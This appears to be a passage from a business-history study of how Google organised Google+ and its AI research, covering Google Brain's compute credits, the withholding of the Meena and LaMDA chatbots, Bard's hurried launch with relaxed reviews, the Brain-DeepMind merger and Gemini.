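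Paul Adams, a leading researcher on social behaviour who had helped devise the main idea behind Google+, left Google for Facebook in December 2010, six months before the launch. He explained on his blog that Google valued "technology, not social science".

### A bonus tied to one goal

Page also changed how Google paid its employees. In April 2011 Search Engine Land's *Reports* quoted what appeared to be a leaked internal document about that year's bonuses. Google would raise or cut many employees' bonuses by up to 25%, depending on how well the company carried out its plan to build "relationships, sharing and identity" into its products.

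This was a weak incentive to work harder. If an engineer's extra effort raised the multiplier by 0.001, which would be a lot for one person in a company of Google's size, the engineer would earn another $20. Nearly all the benefit would go to colleagues, whether or not they had helped.

The bonus scheme probably mattered more as a signal and as a way to stop managers from blocking the strategy. A YouTube manager who refused to connect the site to Google+ would be putting other people's pay at risk. A shared bonus also gives managers a reason to care about each other's results, which coordination requires in Alonso and colleagues' model. But Google linked the bonus to one strategy instead of the whole firm's profits, so employees gained from following that strategy even if they thought it was a mistake.

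The wording also rewarded Google for integrating social features into its products, which it could do without persuading anyone to use them.

### The launch and the forced connections

Google+ opened to invited users on 28 June 2011. *Google's Gundotra Gouges Facebook for Oversharing, Touts Google+* (Boulton, 2011) reports that Gundotra had spent a year and a half on it by October, which would mean about 14 months of development before the launch. The home page looked much like Facebook's, with a stream of friends' updates in the middle. The main difference was Circles, which let people sort their contacts into groups such as family or colleagues and choose which group would see each post. Google+ also had group video chat, called Hangouts, which Facebook did not offer.

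Facebook took Google+ seriously. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, switched on a neon sign reading "lockdown" at headquarters, and staff worked around the clock, partly to copy the most praised features of Google+. Google added more than 100 features to the service in its first 90 days.

Google caught up with Facebook on features about seven years after Facebook's launch and little more than a year after deciding to compete. But Google+ still lacked an important part of Facebook's product, the games and other applications that outside companies had built to work with its network. Steve Yegge, a Google engineer, accidentally published a long internal critique in which he called Google+ "a prime example of our complete failure to understand platforms", as International Business Times reported. Gundotra defended the slow release of tools for outside developers, saying he did not want to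 let people build applications and then withdraw permission for them, according to Silicon UK.

Google put much more effort into connecting Google+ to its own products, and Gundotra promised that it would eventually link them all together. From November 2011, Google used Google+ profiles as the background account for services including Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps. In January 2012, it began mixing Google+ posts into logged-in users' search results. It later required people to have a Google+ profile to comment on YouTube.

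Google also at first required people to sign up under their real names, which led to a dispute known as the "Nymwars". The Conversation's *Is Google+ exec's departure the end for the social network* partly blames Gundotra for this. The rule was especially awkward for people who already used a pseudonym elsewhere on Google.

Google put its other products at risk to help Google+ by connecting them to it. This deliberately tied the products' reputations together, so someone who disliked the new rules for YouTube comments had a reason to resent both YouTube and Google+. Shared reputation was also one source of the conflict that Bresnahan and colleagues found at Microsoft.

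### Registrations and use

Google+ gained users quickly, but measures of what they did there were much less favorable. Page (2011) announced on an earnings call two weeks after the launch that Google+ had more than 10 million users. By October it had 40 million, which Gundotra said was more than Google had expected.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Users after two weeks | More than 10 million |
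| October 2011 | People who had signed up | 40 million |
| January 2012 | Average time each user spent there that month | 3.3 minutes (Facebook: 7.5 hours) |
| October 2013 | Monthly users of anything connected to Google+ | About 540 million |
| October 2013 | Monthly users of the social network itself | About 300 million |
| 2015 | Profiles with 50 or more posts ever | 6.7 million |
| 2018 | Visits that lasted less than five seconds | 90 percent |

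The time estimates come from comScore, and the 2013 figures from Google. Fortune (2015) gave the number of frequent posters and reported an estimate that under 1 percent of 2.2 billion Google users were true users of Google+. The difference arose because Google created a profile automatically when somebody registered for a Google account, so people could join Google+ without wanting to or even noticing.

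The count of active users had a similar problem. The 540 million included people who had clicked a "+1" button, Google's version of Facebook's "Like", or written a comment on YouTube. Each new connection between Google+ and another product could raise the count even if nobody spent more time on the social network. Because the company's own strategy raised the numbers, senior managers could get a misleading picture without anyone hiding bad news from them, as people had at Nokia.

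The 2018 figure is from Google's *Project Strobe*, which announced that the consumer version would close. It also disclosed a software flaw that might have exposed private details from up to 500,000 accounts, so Google had a reason to stress how little people used the service. Google+ had also lost some of its best features by then, so the figure is weak evidence about 2011. But the 2012 estimate of time spent already showed low use seven months after the launch.

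### Why a comparable product was not enough

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A social network's value to a user depends mostly on whether people they already know use it. By autumn 2011, Facebook had about 800 million users.

Suppose someone has 100 friends on Facebook and gets a value of 1 from each. Google+ is a better product, so each friend there would be worth 1.2. If all 100 friends moved, this person would get 120 instead of 100, and so would everyone else in the group. But if only 10 move, Google+ is worth 12 and Facebook is still worth 90. With so few friends there, Google+ would have to be more than nine times as good as Facebook to be the better choice. At 1.2 per friend, it becomes the better choice only after 46 friends have moved.

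Friends deciding whether to move from Facebook to Google+ face the same problem as teams deciding whether to pool their processors, but no manager can decide for them. Page could reassign engineers, but he couldn't make Google's users or their friends switch.

The example is too harsh because people can use two networks at once. Charlene Li, an analyst quoted in Miller's report, thought people might use Google+ for private groups and keep using Facebook to address everyone. But that required them to maintain a second list of friends, and Facebook had already introduced a groups feature, with which users created 50 million groups in six months.

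Google had enormous distribution through Gmail, YouTube and Android phones, and Microsoft's success against Netscape shows why it might have expected that to be enough. Distribution did produce registrations for Google+, but it could not make a person's friends post anything. Microsoft did not have this problem with Internet Explorer, because someone could browse the web with it even if all their friends used Netscape.

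### The wrong goal, or an impossible one

James Whittaker, a development director on Google+, blamed the choice of goal. After leaving, he wrote that the company had declared online sharing broken when people were sharing happily without Google (Whittaker, 2012). He could not interest his teenage daughter in Google+. She told him that "social is people and the people are on Facebook".

Whittaker also said that ideas that did not put Google+ at the centre became a distraction. Google closed Google Labs, where it had shown experimental products to the public, and employees' 20 percent projects lost their standing. He thought Google had given up the culture that produced Gmail and Chrome. His account needs some caution, because he had joined only in 2009 and, as The Register's *Ex-Google man laments Larry Page's 'single corporate-mandated focus'* (2012) noted, had moved between Google and its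 rival Microsoft. But he was close enough to the project to see it fail, and he says he had believed in it.

Others found fault with the product. An insider told Business Insider (*Why Google+ failed, according to Google insiders*) that sorting contacts into Circles took more thought than adding a friend on Facebook. Google had also moved too slowly on mobile phones, where its high-resolution photos took a while to load. Brian Blau, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fortune (2014) that Google had missed its opportunity in the mid-2000s and was now competing "on Facebook's terms".

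Blau's remark also supports the other reading, that by 2011 Google could not have beaten Facebook however it was organised. Orkut and Buzz had failed under looser direction, and Google+ failed under very close direction even though it had plenty of money and many reviewers liked it. Better photos on phones would not have brought users' friends to Google+.

Established networks do lose, however. Facebook overtook Myspace, and Instagram and Snapchat, neither of which began as a copy of Facebook, found large audiences while Google+ was failing. A different goal would not have guaranteed Google+ success, since many start-ups with original ideas also failed, but it would have given people a reason to join before their friends did.

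The two readings fit together fairly well. Network effects better explain why so few people used Google+, while the choice of goal explains why Google spent so much on a contest it was unlikely to win. Aghion and Tirole's argument that senior managers can direct an imitation more safely than an invention applies only partly here. Page could see Facebook's pages and buttons and have engineers reproduce them, but Google could not copy Facebook's users, who were its most valuable part.

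Strong network effects make the problem worse for central direction, because a rival may be too far ahead to catch by the time it has shown what to build. While Orkut still had a chance, Google had little reason to assign many people to it.

Google also probably did not need to win. It still dominated search in 2020, a year after it closed Google+, although some of its engineers had argued that a web built around friends would displace search.

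### What Google kept

Gundotra left in April 2014, and Business Insider's source said there was no succession plan. In 2015 Google began to undo the forced connections, starting with YouTube, and split what remained into Photos and Streams. Fortune (2015) reported that estimates of monthly users ranged from 4–6 million to 300 million. Google+ closed to consumers on 2 April 2019 (Segarra, 2019, *Google+ Will Officially Shut Down on April 2*). Google kept a version for companies, whose employees already had a reason to talk to each other, and later moved those customers to other products.

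Two parts of Google+ did much better on their own. Google made Hangouts a separate service in 2013 and launched Google Photos in May 2015, and 9to5Google describes both as wildly popular. Photos grew out of backup and editing tools built by the Google+ team, so some of the project's engineering remained useful. People can store and search photos even if nobody they know uses the service. The same is true of chatbots, so Google did not face the obstacle that defeated Google+ when it pooled its AI teams after 2022.

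## Google Brain before ChatGPT: free research without a concentrated effort

Google's senior managers chose the goal for Google+ and assigned hundreds of engineers to it. By contrast, researchers at Google Brain, a group founded in 2011 to work on neural networks, mostly chose their own projects. In 2017 some of them invented the transformer. But OpenAI was the first to scale the design up to the size of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and it then turned the design into a popular chatbot.

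Researcher freedom helps explain why Google was late to train a model that large, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Google built chatbots and then kept them inside the company.

### Who chose the projects

Jeff Dean, an engineer who had been interested in neural networks since college, built up Brain within Google X, a division run by Google co-founder Sergey Brin. In Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), Brin recalls telling Dean to do whatever he wanted. One early project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The frames had no labels, but one of the network's artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean told Patel that the network was probably 50 times bigger than earlier ones, and that the results convinced him to keep making networks larger.

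Brain's members "set their own research agenda", according to Google Research's *Google Brain Team*, while the group kept a mix of safe and risky projects. Brain also trained newcomers, and Google Research's *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research* (2017) reports that the 27 people in Brain's first one-year residency wrote more than 40 papers that top conferences accepted.

Brian Lee, who worked at Brain on machine learning for smell, made the case for this freedom in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (Modern Descartes, 2023). He wrote most of the essay in December 2022 and published it the following April, after Google had laid him off. Lee asks why a company would pay people about ten times what a university would to do research with no obvious product. He answers in part that a few famous researchers help a company hire thousands of ordinary machine-learning engineers, and that Google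 also had experts on hand if a rival surprised it.

Brain's research gave Google the transformer, a much better Google Translate, the TPU (Google's own AI chip) and TensorFlow, a widely used set of tools for building neural networks. Lee's main argument rests on these results, which he credits to Brain's bottom-up culture. He thinks business managers would have destroyed that culture. In the early years, only the researchers could judge what neural networks might do, and Aghion and Tirole's model most favours leaving decisions to subordinates in that situation.

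For some time, Google based researchers' promotions partly on outside recognition of their work. Lee infers that even senior researchers had trouble judging each other's results, so managers would have been unable to. The rule also gave researchers a reason to publish something new under their own names instead of helping with someone else's large project.

Brain published a great deal, partly for prestige and partly because researchers who left would take their knowledge with them anyway. Lee adds that Google gained when the whole field advanced. Suppose research that costs Google 20 adds 100 to the industry's profits. If Google gets 30 of that, it is 10 better off. But if a rival uses the paper to take 15 of Google's existing profits, Google ends up 5 worse off. Lee thought this had become a real danger once OpenAI allied with Microsoft, which had the customers and compute to use such research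 as widely as Google could.

Lee writes that Google did not know how to profit from Brain's discoveries, and that competitors overtook TensorFlow within a few years.

### How the transformer came about

The transformer began with a conversation over lunch, according to a 2023 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Translation software then read a sentence one word at a time, which was slow and wasted the ability of AI chips to do many calculations at once. Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google researcher, had been exploring "attention", a method for identifying which words in a sentence matter most to each other. He and his colleagues proposed relying on attention and processing all the words together.

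Many people at Google found the idea hard to believe. Llion Jones, who joined the project, recalled that it "sounded mad". But Jones then watched the system process a sentence about an animal that didn't cross the street "because it was too tired". The system could tell that "it" meant the animal, and that "it" would mean the street if the last word were "wide".

Eight people eventually worked on the paper, after about five months of experiments. The project is good evidence for autonomy because the group formed around an idea that many of their colleagues doubted. A manager who had consulted those colleagues before approving it might well have rejected it.

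Brain's researchers had much less freedom to turn an idea into a product. Former staff told the columnist they needed approval from several layers of management. Illia Polosukhin, one of the eight, said Google acted only on ideas that could become billion-dollar businesses. According to the column, Brain also lacked a clear strategic direction, which left many researchers preoccupied with their careers and their visibility on papers.

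### One credit each

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI for about two and a half years, during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, then spent a year leading Google's work on large language models and helping to run Brain. In the 2024 Latent Space interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls waking up anxious every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3, because Google had more compute and had invented the underlying technology. Google also employed Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns).

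Luan says that once he worked at Google, he understood why it had not been first. Brain shared out its chips through what he calls the Brain Credit Marketplace. Everyone had a credit, and supply and demand determined how many chips it bought. To run a very large job, a researcher had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to pause their own work.

If a run needs the consent of 19 particular colleagues, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them agree is only about 14 percent (0.9^19). To make that chance even, each would have to agree with probability above 0.96.

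Pooling was easier than this suggests, because one person's credit was as good as another's. If a researcher can ask 30 people, needs any 19 of them, and each agrees with a probability of 0.7, the run goes ahead about 84 percent of the time. But 0.7 may be far too high when agreeing means stopping one's own research for a month or two. If only one person in five agrees, the researcher has to ask about 95 people to expect 19 credits.

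The main obstacle was therefore probably that each contributor stood to gain little. Someone whose promotion depended on outside recognition would give up a paper of their own to become one of many names on another. A manager could have reassigned the chips, or rewarded people for contributing them.

Shazeer confirmed to Patel that everyone at Brain had one credit and could pool it with others, and agreed that this was like a universal basic income. He defended the system, arguing that when managers hand out chips, every group has a reason to say its project is going well, and managers hear this from hundreds of groups. People with a guaranteed share can more easily admit that an idea has failed and try something else. Shazeer contrasted this with Gemini, Google's later family of models, where mostly top-down direction had produced more collaboration and less duplication. He wanted some of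 each approach. His defence of the credits deserves some weight because Luan thinks Google should have given him half of its TPUs.

### OpenAI's few large bets

Luan says part of his job at OpenAI was to move the company from purely bottom-up research towards a few "giant swings". OpenAI left some room for individual projects, but it picked a small number of scientific results to aim for and did not care whether the methods were new. Like an investor managing a portfolio, he says, a research leader persuades people to work on the best ideas, moves resources to whatever starts working, and closes some of the other projects. He says Google lacked the ability to do this.

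The GPT-2 paper shows how the two labs' incentives differed. Luan remembers that its description of the model was about a paragraph long, because the model was a standard transformer. He and his colleague Alec Radford expected established researchers to complain that the paper contained nothing new. A Brain researcher seeking promotion would have had good reason to avoid such a project.

Luan was still at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, so his explanation of what went wrong at Google before then relies partly on what he later saw at Google. By the time of the interview, he was running a start-up, Adept, and predicted that new companies would beat the existing labs by being more focused.

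Not every large bet at OpenAI led towards ChatGPT either. One was a program that learned to play the video game Dota by trial and error, and Luan now thinks learning everything from scratch this way is a very slow route to general AI. The interviewer recalled that the GPT work, by contrast, grew out of Radford's own obsession with transformers, and Luan agreed. If so, OpenAI also left a researcher free at first and concentrated resources later, much as Aghion and colleagues recommend.

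Brain did manage some large training runs under the credit system. Two of them produced its best-known chatbots, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) and *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022).

| | Meena | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Paper published | January 2020 | January 2022 |
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 137 billion |
| Training text | 40 billion words | 1.56 trillion words |
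| Longest training run described | 30 days on 1,024 chips | 58 days on 1,024 chips |

Meena was much smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but LaMDA was fairly close in size. The LaMDA paper appeared about 20 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when a model was finished, since a lab may describe it much later, but they suggest that the credit system delayed Google's largest language models rather than preventing them.

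Google could also have bought more chips. Brin said in 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" after the transformer paper, because it did not take the discovery seriously enough or invest in scaling up compute. Brain's researchers could decide how to divide the chips they had, but only senior managers could decide how much Google would spend on language models. If those managers had centrally set aside a separate cluster for Shazeer, he would not have needed anyone's credit, and his colleagues would have been as free as before to do their own work.

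Brin was speaking with hindsight, and it was much less clear in 2017 that such spending would pay off. Still, his admission suggests that researchers' freedom was not the only cause of the delay.

### The chatbots Google did not release

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began Meena as a side project to build a chatbot that could imitate human conversation better than any before it. To test it, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers hold about 100 conversations with it and judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but not a specific one. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best older chatbots.

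The judges had to reject any reply that seemed factually wrong, but the test did not score accuracy separately. Google said in its announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), that it was not releasing a public demonstration because it still had to work on safety and bias.

De Freitas's team had wanted at least a limited release of Meena. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. Shazeer then joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, he and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented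 with it, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google considered releasing a version a year later. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, says the company decided against it after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. Google later fired him and says his concerns had no merit.

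De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021. Pichai had asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but had not promised to release it. They founded Character Technologies that November and released software for making role-playing chatbots the next year. Their quick launch suggests they had been waiting for permission more than for better technology, although a start-up also had much less to lose from a bad answer.

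By July 2023 the transformer paper's other co-authors had also left Google or were about to, and Jones was the last to go. Advisor Perspectives values the co-authors' businesses at about $4.1 billion in total. Lee thought people were leaving Brain largely because they felt Google was holding back important research, but the co-authors' reasons varied, and Polosukhin had been preparing to leave even before the paper.

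Google offered its researchers freedom and high pay, but De Freitas and Shazeer left because the company would not let them release what they had made. Shazeer returned in 2024.

### Errors, reputation and the search business

The worries about accuracy were well founded. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making LaMDA larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for its safety and accuracy. Training it further on examples that people had rated and letting it consult a search system helped considerably. Yet when the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30 percent of its replies contained facts that could not be traced to a known source, a high rate for a company whose main business is answering questions.

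Google also had reason to fear embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google disputed this. Fox Business reports that such episodes made executives wary that public demonstrations might harm the company's reputation and its search advertising. Brin has since said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people".

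A Google spokesman said the chatbot went through many reviews over the years and that the company barred it from wider release for various reasons. Each refusal may have been sensible, but so many reviews can stop even a good product.

The US Justice Department suspected that Google was well ahead in generative AI and held the technology back to protect its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). The department pointed to how fast Google launched its own AI tools once Microsoft began competing in the field. Google's executives testified that they had been cautious because the technology was dangerous.

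The fast launch is consistent with both accounts. After ChatGPT succeeded, waiting no longer protected Google's search profits. ChatGPT's success also showed that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one posed less risk to Google's reputation.

Dean gave Patel another explanation. During the pandemic, many Google employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch. But the company judged chatbots by the standards of search, where an answer should ideally be right every time, and did not appreciate how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet. Kasper's engineers did something similar when they used an old checklist to examine Canon's new machine. Dean's explanation is more flattering to Google than the Justice Department's, and he helped to run the research.

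Whatever their main motive, the researchers' superiors refused to let them release a chatbot. More autonomy would probably have led to an earlier launch, though perhaps also to a scandal like Tay.

### DeepMind had direction but no chatbot

Google owned a second large AI lab, DeepMind in London, which it had bought in 2014. A former engineer told WIRED in March 2025 that working there felt "like an army", and Lee contrasts its top-down culture with Brain's bottom-up one. DeepMind had great success with some goals. Its AlphaGo program beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. But like Brain, DeepMind released no popular chatbot before ChatGPT.

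DeepMind's leaders could concentrate people on a goal, but they chose games and science, which seriously weakens the claim that free research was why Google lacked an early chatbot. Central direction would have produced one only if the person in charge had wanted it, and before November 2022 there was no hit product to copy. Bill Gates had full authority over Microsoft in 1994 and still decided against a browser.

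DeepMind is an imperfect comparison because it also had an important kind of freedom. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) notes that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue speculative research without worrying much about revenue. Their own leaders may have directed them closely, but they had considerable freedom from Google's commercial needs. Google also owned both labs and had a search business to protect, so the same caution could have kept a chatbot from either lab off the market.

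The stronger argument against free research is that Brain's system of compute credits probably made it harder to train a very large model early. DeepMind's record does not contradict this, but Google had also divided its compute between the two labs. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said in an interview that even Google did not have enough compute for two separate efforts to build the most advanced models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Brain's researchers could pool their credits and Hassabis could direct his own staff, but neither lab could take the other's chips. Only Pichai could make that decision, and he combined the labs in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

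## Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had LaMDA, two of the world's leading AI labs and a great deal of compute. But its executives would not release a chatbot, and the two labs were training separate models. The executives changed their minds within weeks, and Google merged the labs less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. Google took about a year to produce a model that looked like OpenAI's equal and about three years to take the lead, which it held only briefly.

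### A hundred days to build Bard

Sundar Pichai declared a "code red" in December 2022. He called in Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019 and mostly left him to run the company. They held several meetings with executives and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search, according to a New York Times report that ran in Deccan Herald in January 2023. The Times also reviewed a slide presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023.

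A list that long does little to focus anyone's work. The projects in the slides included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones and an app for viewing shoes in 3D.

Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a ChatGPT rival code-named Bard. Quartz attributes the deadline to a March 2025 WIRED investigation, which drew on interviews with Hsiao and more than 50 current and former employees. WIRED also reported that Google took about 100 people from other teams without giving those teams a choice. Hsiao recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast".

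Bard's team of a hundred people was small compared with the hundreds of engineers who built Google+. It needed fewer people because it started from LaMDA and mainly had to turn an existing model into a product. Much of the early speed probably came from permission to release something, which De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted for years.

### The telescope error

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology. On 8 February, just before Google's presentation, Reuters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. In the advertisement, someone asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had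 done that in 2004.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9 percent. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger blame both the error and the presentation, which gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. A Google spokesperson said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with a group of trusted testers. Google had therefore advertised Bard before this testing had properly begun.

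Pichai then asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, in a memo that CMSWire describes. About 80,000 took part, according to Fortune (2023). If they all gave the time he asked for, their testing added up to 80 to 160 years of full-time work in a few weeks. Few researchers could have organised a test that large without the chief executive. But Google had tested Buzz on its own staff and missed what would upset people outside the company, so the number of testers is only a rough guide to how much they could find.

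Some employees thought their leaders had panicked. At a company meeting in early March, one asked about a "demoralizing" first demonstration and another called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy" (Fortune, 2023). Pichai disagreed and said Google had worked on AI for a long time.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. The same day, Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong".

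### Easier reviews

Google also lowered its standards for release. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. A product still needed 100 percent for child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent, rather than 99, might be enough to launch when it came to fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

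One employee who tested Bard wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them. WIRED later reported that Google had shortened its responsibility review.

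Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

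In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, Google turned a veto into advice. That lets through more good products and more bad ones, and it makes most sense when a bad launch does little damage. Calling a product an "experiment" was a way to limit the damage, since employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of anything with that label. The fall in the share price suggests that investors, at least, were less forgiving. Bloomberg did not describe anyone harmed by following Bard's advice.

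Formal reviews may have contributed less to the earlier delay than Google's engineers thought. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for some sensitive subjects and work for cloud customers. Executives had refused to release Meena and LaMDA, and executives also reversed that policy once ChatGPT became popular.

Google's leaders also knew more about Bard's faults than Nokia's executives knew about problems with their phones. Thousands of Google employees could read the bad news, and the senior group that approved the launch had the reviewers' analysis. But Bloomberg reported that Google had begun to restrict discussion on internal mailing lists, and that ethics staff had come to feel it was futile to object. If so, later warnings may have been less likely to reach senior leaders.

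### Dean's memo

Google now had a chatbot, Bard, but its research was still divided. Google Brain and other parts of Google Research had projects on language models and on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and a model, Flamingo, that combined text with images.

Jeff Dean, who had built up Brain, wrote a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources", as he recalled in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. The interviewer had raised Luan's view that Google lost ground by giving everyone a quota of compute, and Dean said he somewhat agreed. He objected that Google was dividing its best people and ideas as well as its chips. He proposed a single effort to train one model that would be multimodal from the start and good at everything.

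That proposal became Gemini. Dean chose the name, which is Latin for "twins", because two organisations were coming together. It was also the name of the NASA programme that prepared for Apollo.

The memo does not fit neatly into a contrast between managers who direct and researchers who want freedom. Dean had told Brain's researchers for years that they could set their own agenda, and he was also one of the few people senior enough to see what all the groups were doing. Pichai had the formal authority to combine the groups, but he probably depended on someone like Dean to tell him that their separate models overlapped and that building a single one made technical sense.

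### The merger

Pichai announced on 20 April 2023 that Brain and DeepMind would become one unit, Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and his first task was to lead work on a series of multimodal models. Google called this an elevated role, while Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that he was moving out of management. The rest of Google Research reported to James Manyika and kept subjects such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate.

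In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. A new Scientific Board, drawn from the different organisations, would oversee the direction of research. So Brain's people kept some say in what the unit worked on, but they now had a chief executive who was used to choosing goals for a whole lab.

The main economic argument for the merger came from Hassabis, who said that even Google lacked the compute for two such efforts. He also told Lichtenberg that having two groups was "getting complicated".

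DeepMind's research on Chinchilla gives a rough idea of what pooling chips can achieve. It found that a lab with more compute should increase model size and training text in about equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so if Brain and DeepMind had equal clusters, combining them would allow a model about 1.4 times as large, trained on about 1.4 times as much text. That is a useful gain, but Google can get it only once, and further growth has to come from buying chips or taking them from other work.

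An outside estimate suggests that Hassabis's explanation may be incomplete. While Google was building Gemini, Sifted cited a forecast by the semiconductor publication SemiAnalysis that Google would have five times as much compute as OpenAI by the end of the year and 20 times as much a year later. If the first figure was right, half of Google's compute would still have been two and a half times what OpenAI had. Hassabis may have meant only the compute left over after search, YouTube and cloud customers had used what they needed, and the SemiAnalysis figures were only forecasts. But he also had an interest in defending a merger that put him in charge, and the comparison suggests that duplicated work and scattered experts were at least as serious a problem as a shortage of chips.

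### Who gave up compute

WIRED reported that other research at Google lost servers as Gemini took priority. In announcing the merger, Pichai and Hassabis did not name any project that would lose chips. Research that needed a lot of computing but would not soon help a language model was probably most at risk. Former employees told Sifted that the merger's effect on people doing more fundamental research was still unclear.

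The pooling also took longer than the announcement implied. In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai was still moving model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company was also unifying its machine-learning infrastructure groups, partly to allow "smarter compute allocation".

Brin, meanwhile, had started working at Google again. In 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week, and Hassabis says Brin programmed on recent projects, particularly Gemini. Brin also helped ensure the largest training runs got the resources they needed. In a February 2025 memo, he told employees that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity and advised them to be in the office at least every weekday.

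Brin's presence in the lab could speed up decisions about chips, since few managers would want to argue with a founder. It may also have made bad news harder to hide, because he could read the code himself. Vuori and Huy thought Jobs's technical knowledge protected Apple in a similar way.

### One model for every product

Google unveiled Gemini in December 2023. It beat ChatGPT on most industry benchmarks, according to Quartz. Google later renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini.

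Combining the labs' work on a single model also let Google make cheaper models from it, through a technique called distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns only which word came next in a text. In distillation, a small model also learns the probability a large model gave to every possible next word, which provides much more information. Dean, who helped invent the method in 2014, said that for several generations it had made Flash, the small version of Gemini, as good as or better than the previous generation's much larger Pro version.

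A lab has to train a large model before it can distil it into smaller ones. The cost of that training would have been hard to justify for Gmail, YouTube or search alone, but all three could share the result. Sharing the model in this way is probably the best argument for building it centrally, and is the opposite of the diseconomies of scope that Microsoft faced with its browser.

In February 2024, Google withdrew Gemini's tool for generating pictures of people after it produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo, according to *How Google Pulled Off Its Stunning, Rapid-Fire AI Turnaround* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Hsiao gave the team time to repair the tool, and it returned in August. Three months after the withdrawal, Google's AI answers in search recommended eating rocks.

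Easier reviews may have contributed to these failures, but Kantrowitz says Google made fewer embarrassing mistakes in 2025, when it was moving even faster. An employee told him that in search, "lots of processes and lots of reviews just didn't happen anymore". People inside the company credited the improvement to Pichai's reaction to the earlier mistakes. Better models probably helped too, since they make fewer errors for reviewers to catch.

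### Ideas from small teams

Long context and NotebookLM, two of Google's most distinctive successes of this period, began in small teams. Long context is the ability to take in a great deal of material at once. NotebookLM answers questions about documents a user supplies and can turn them into an audio discussion.

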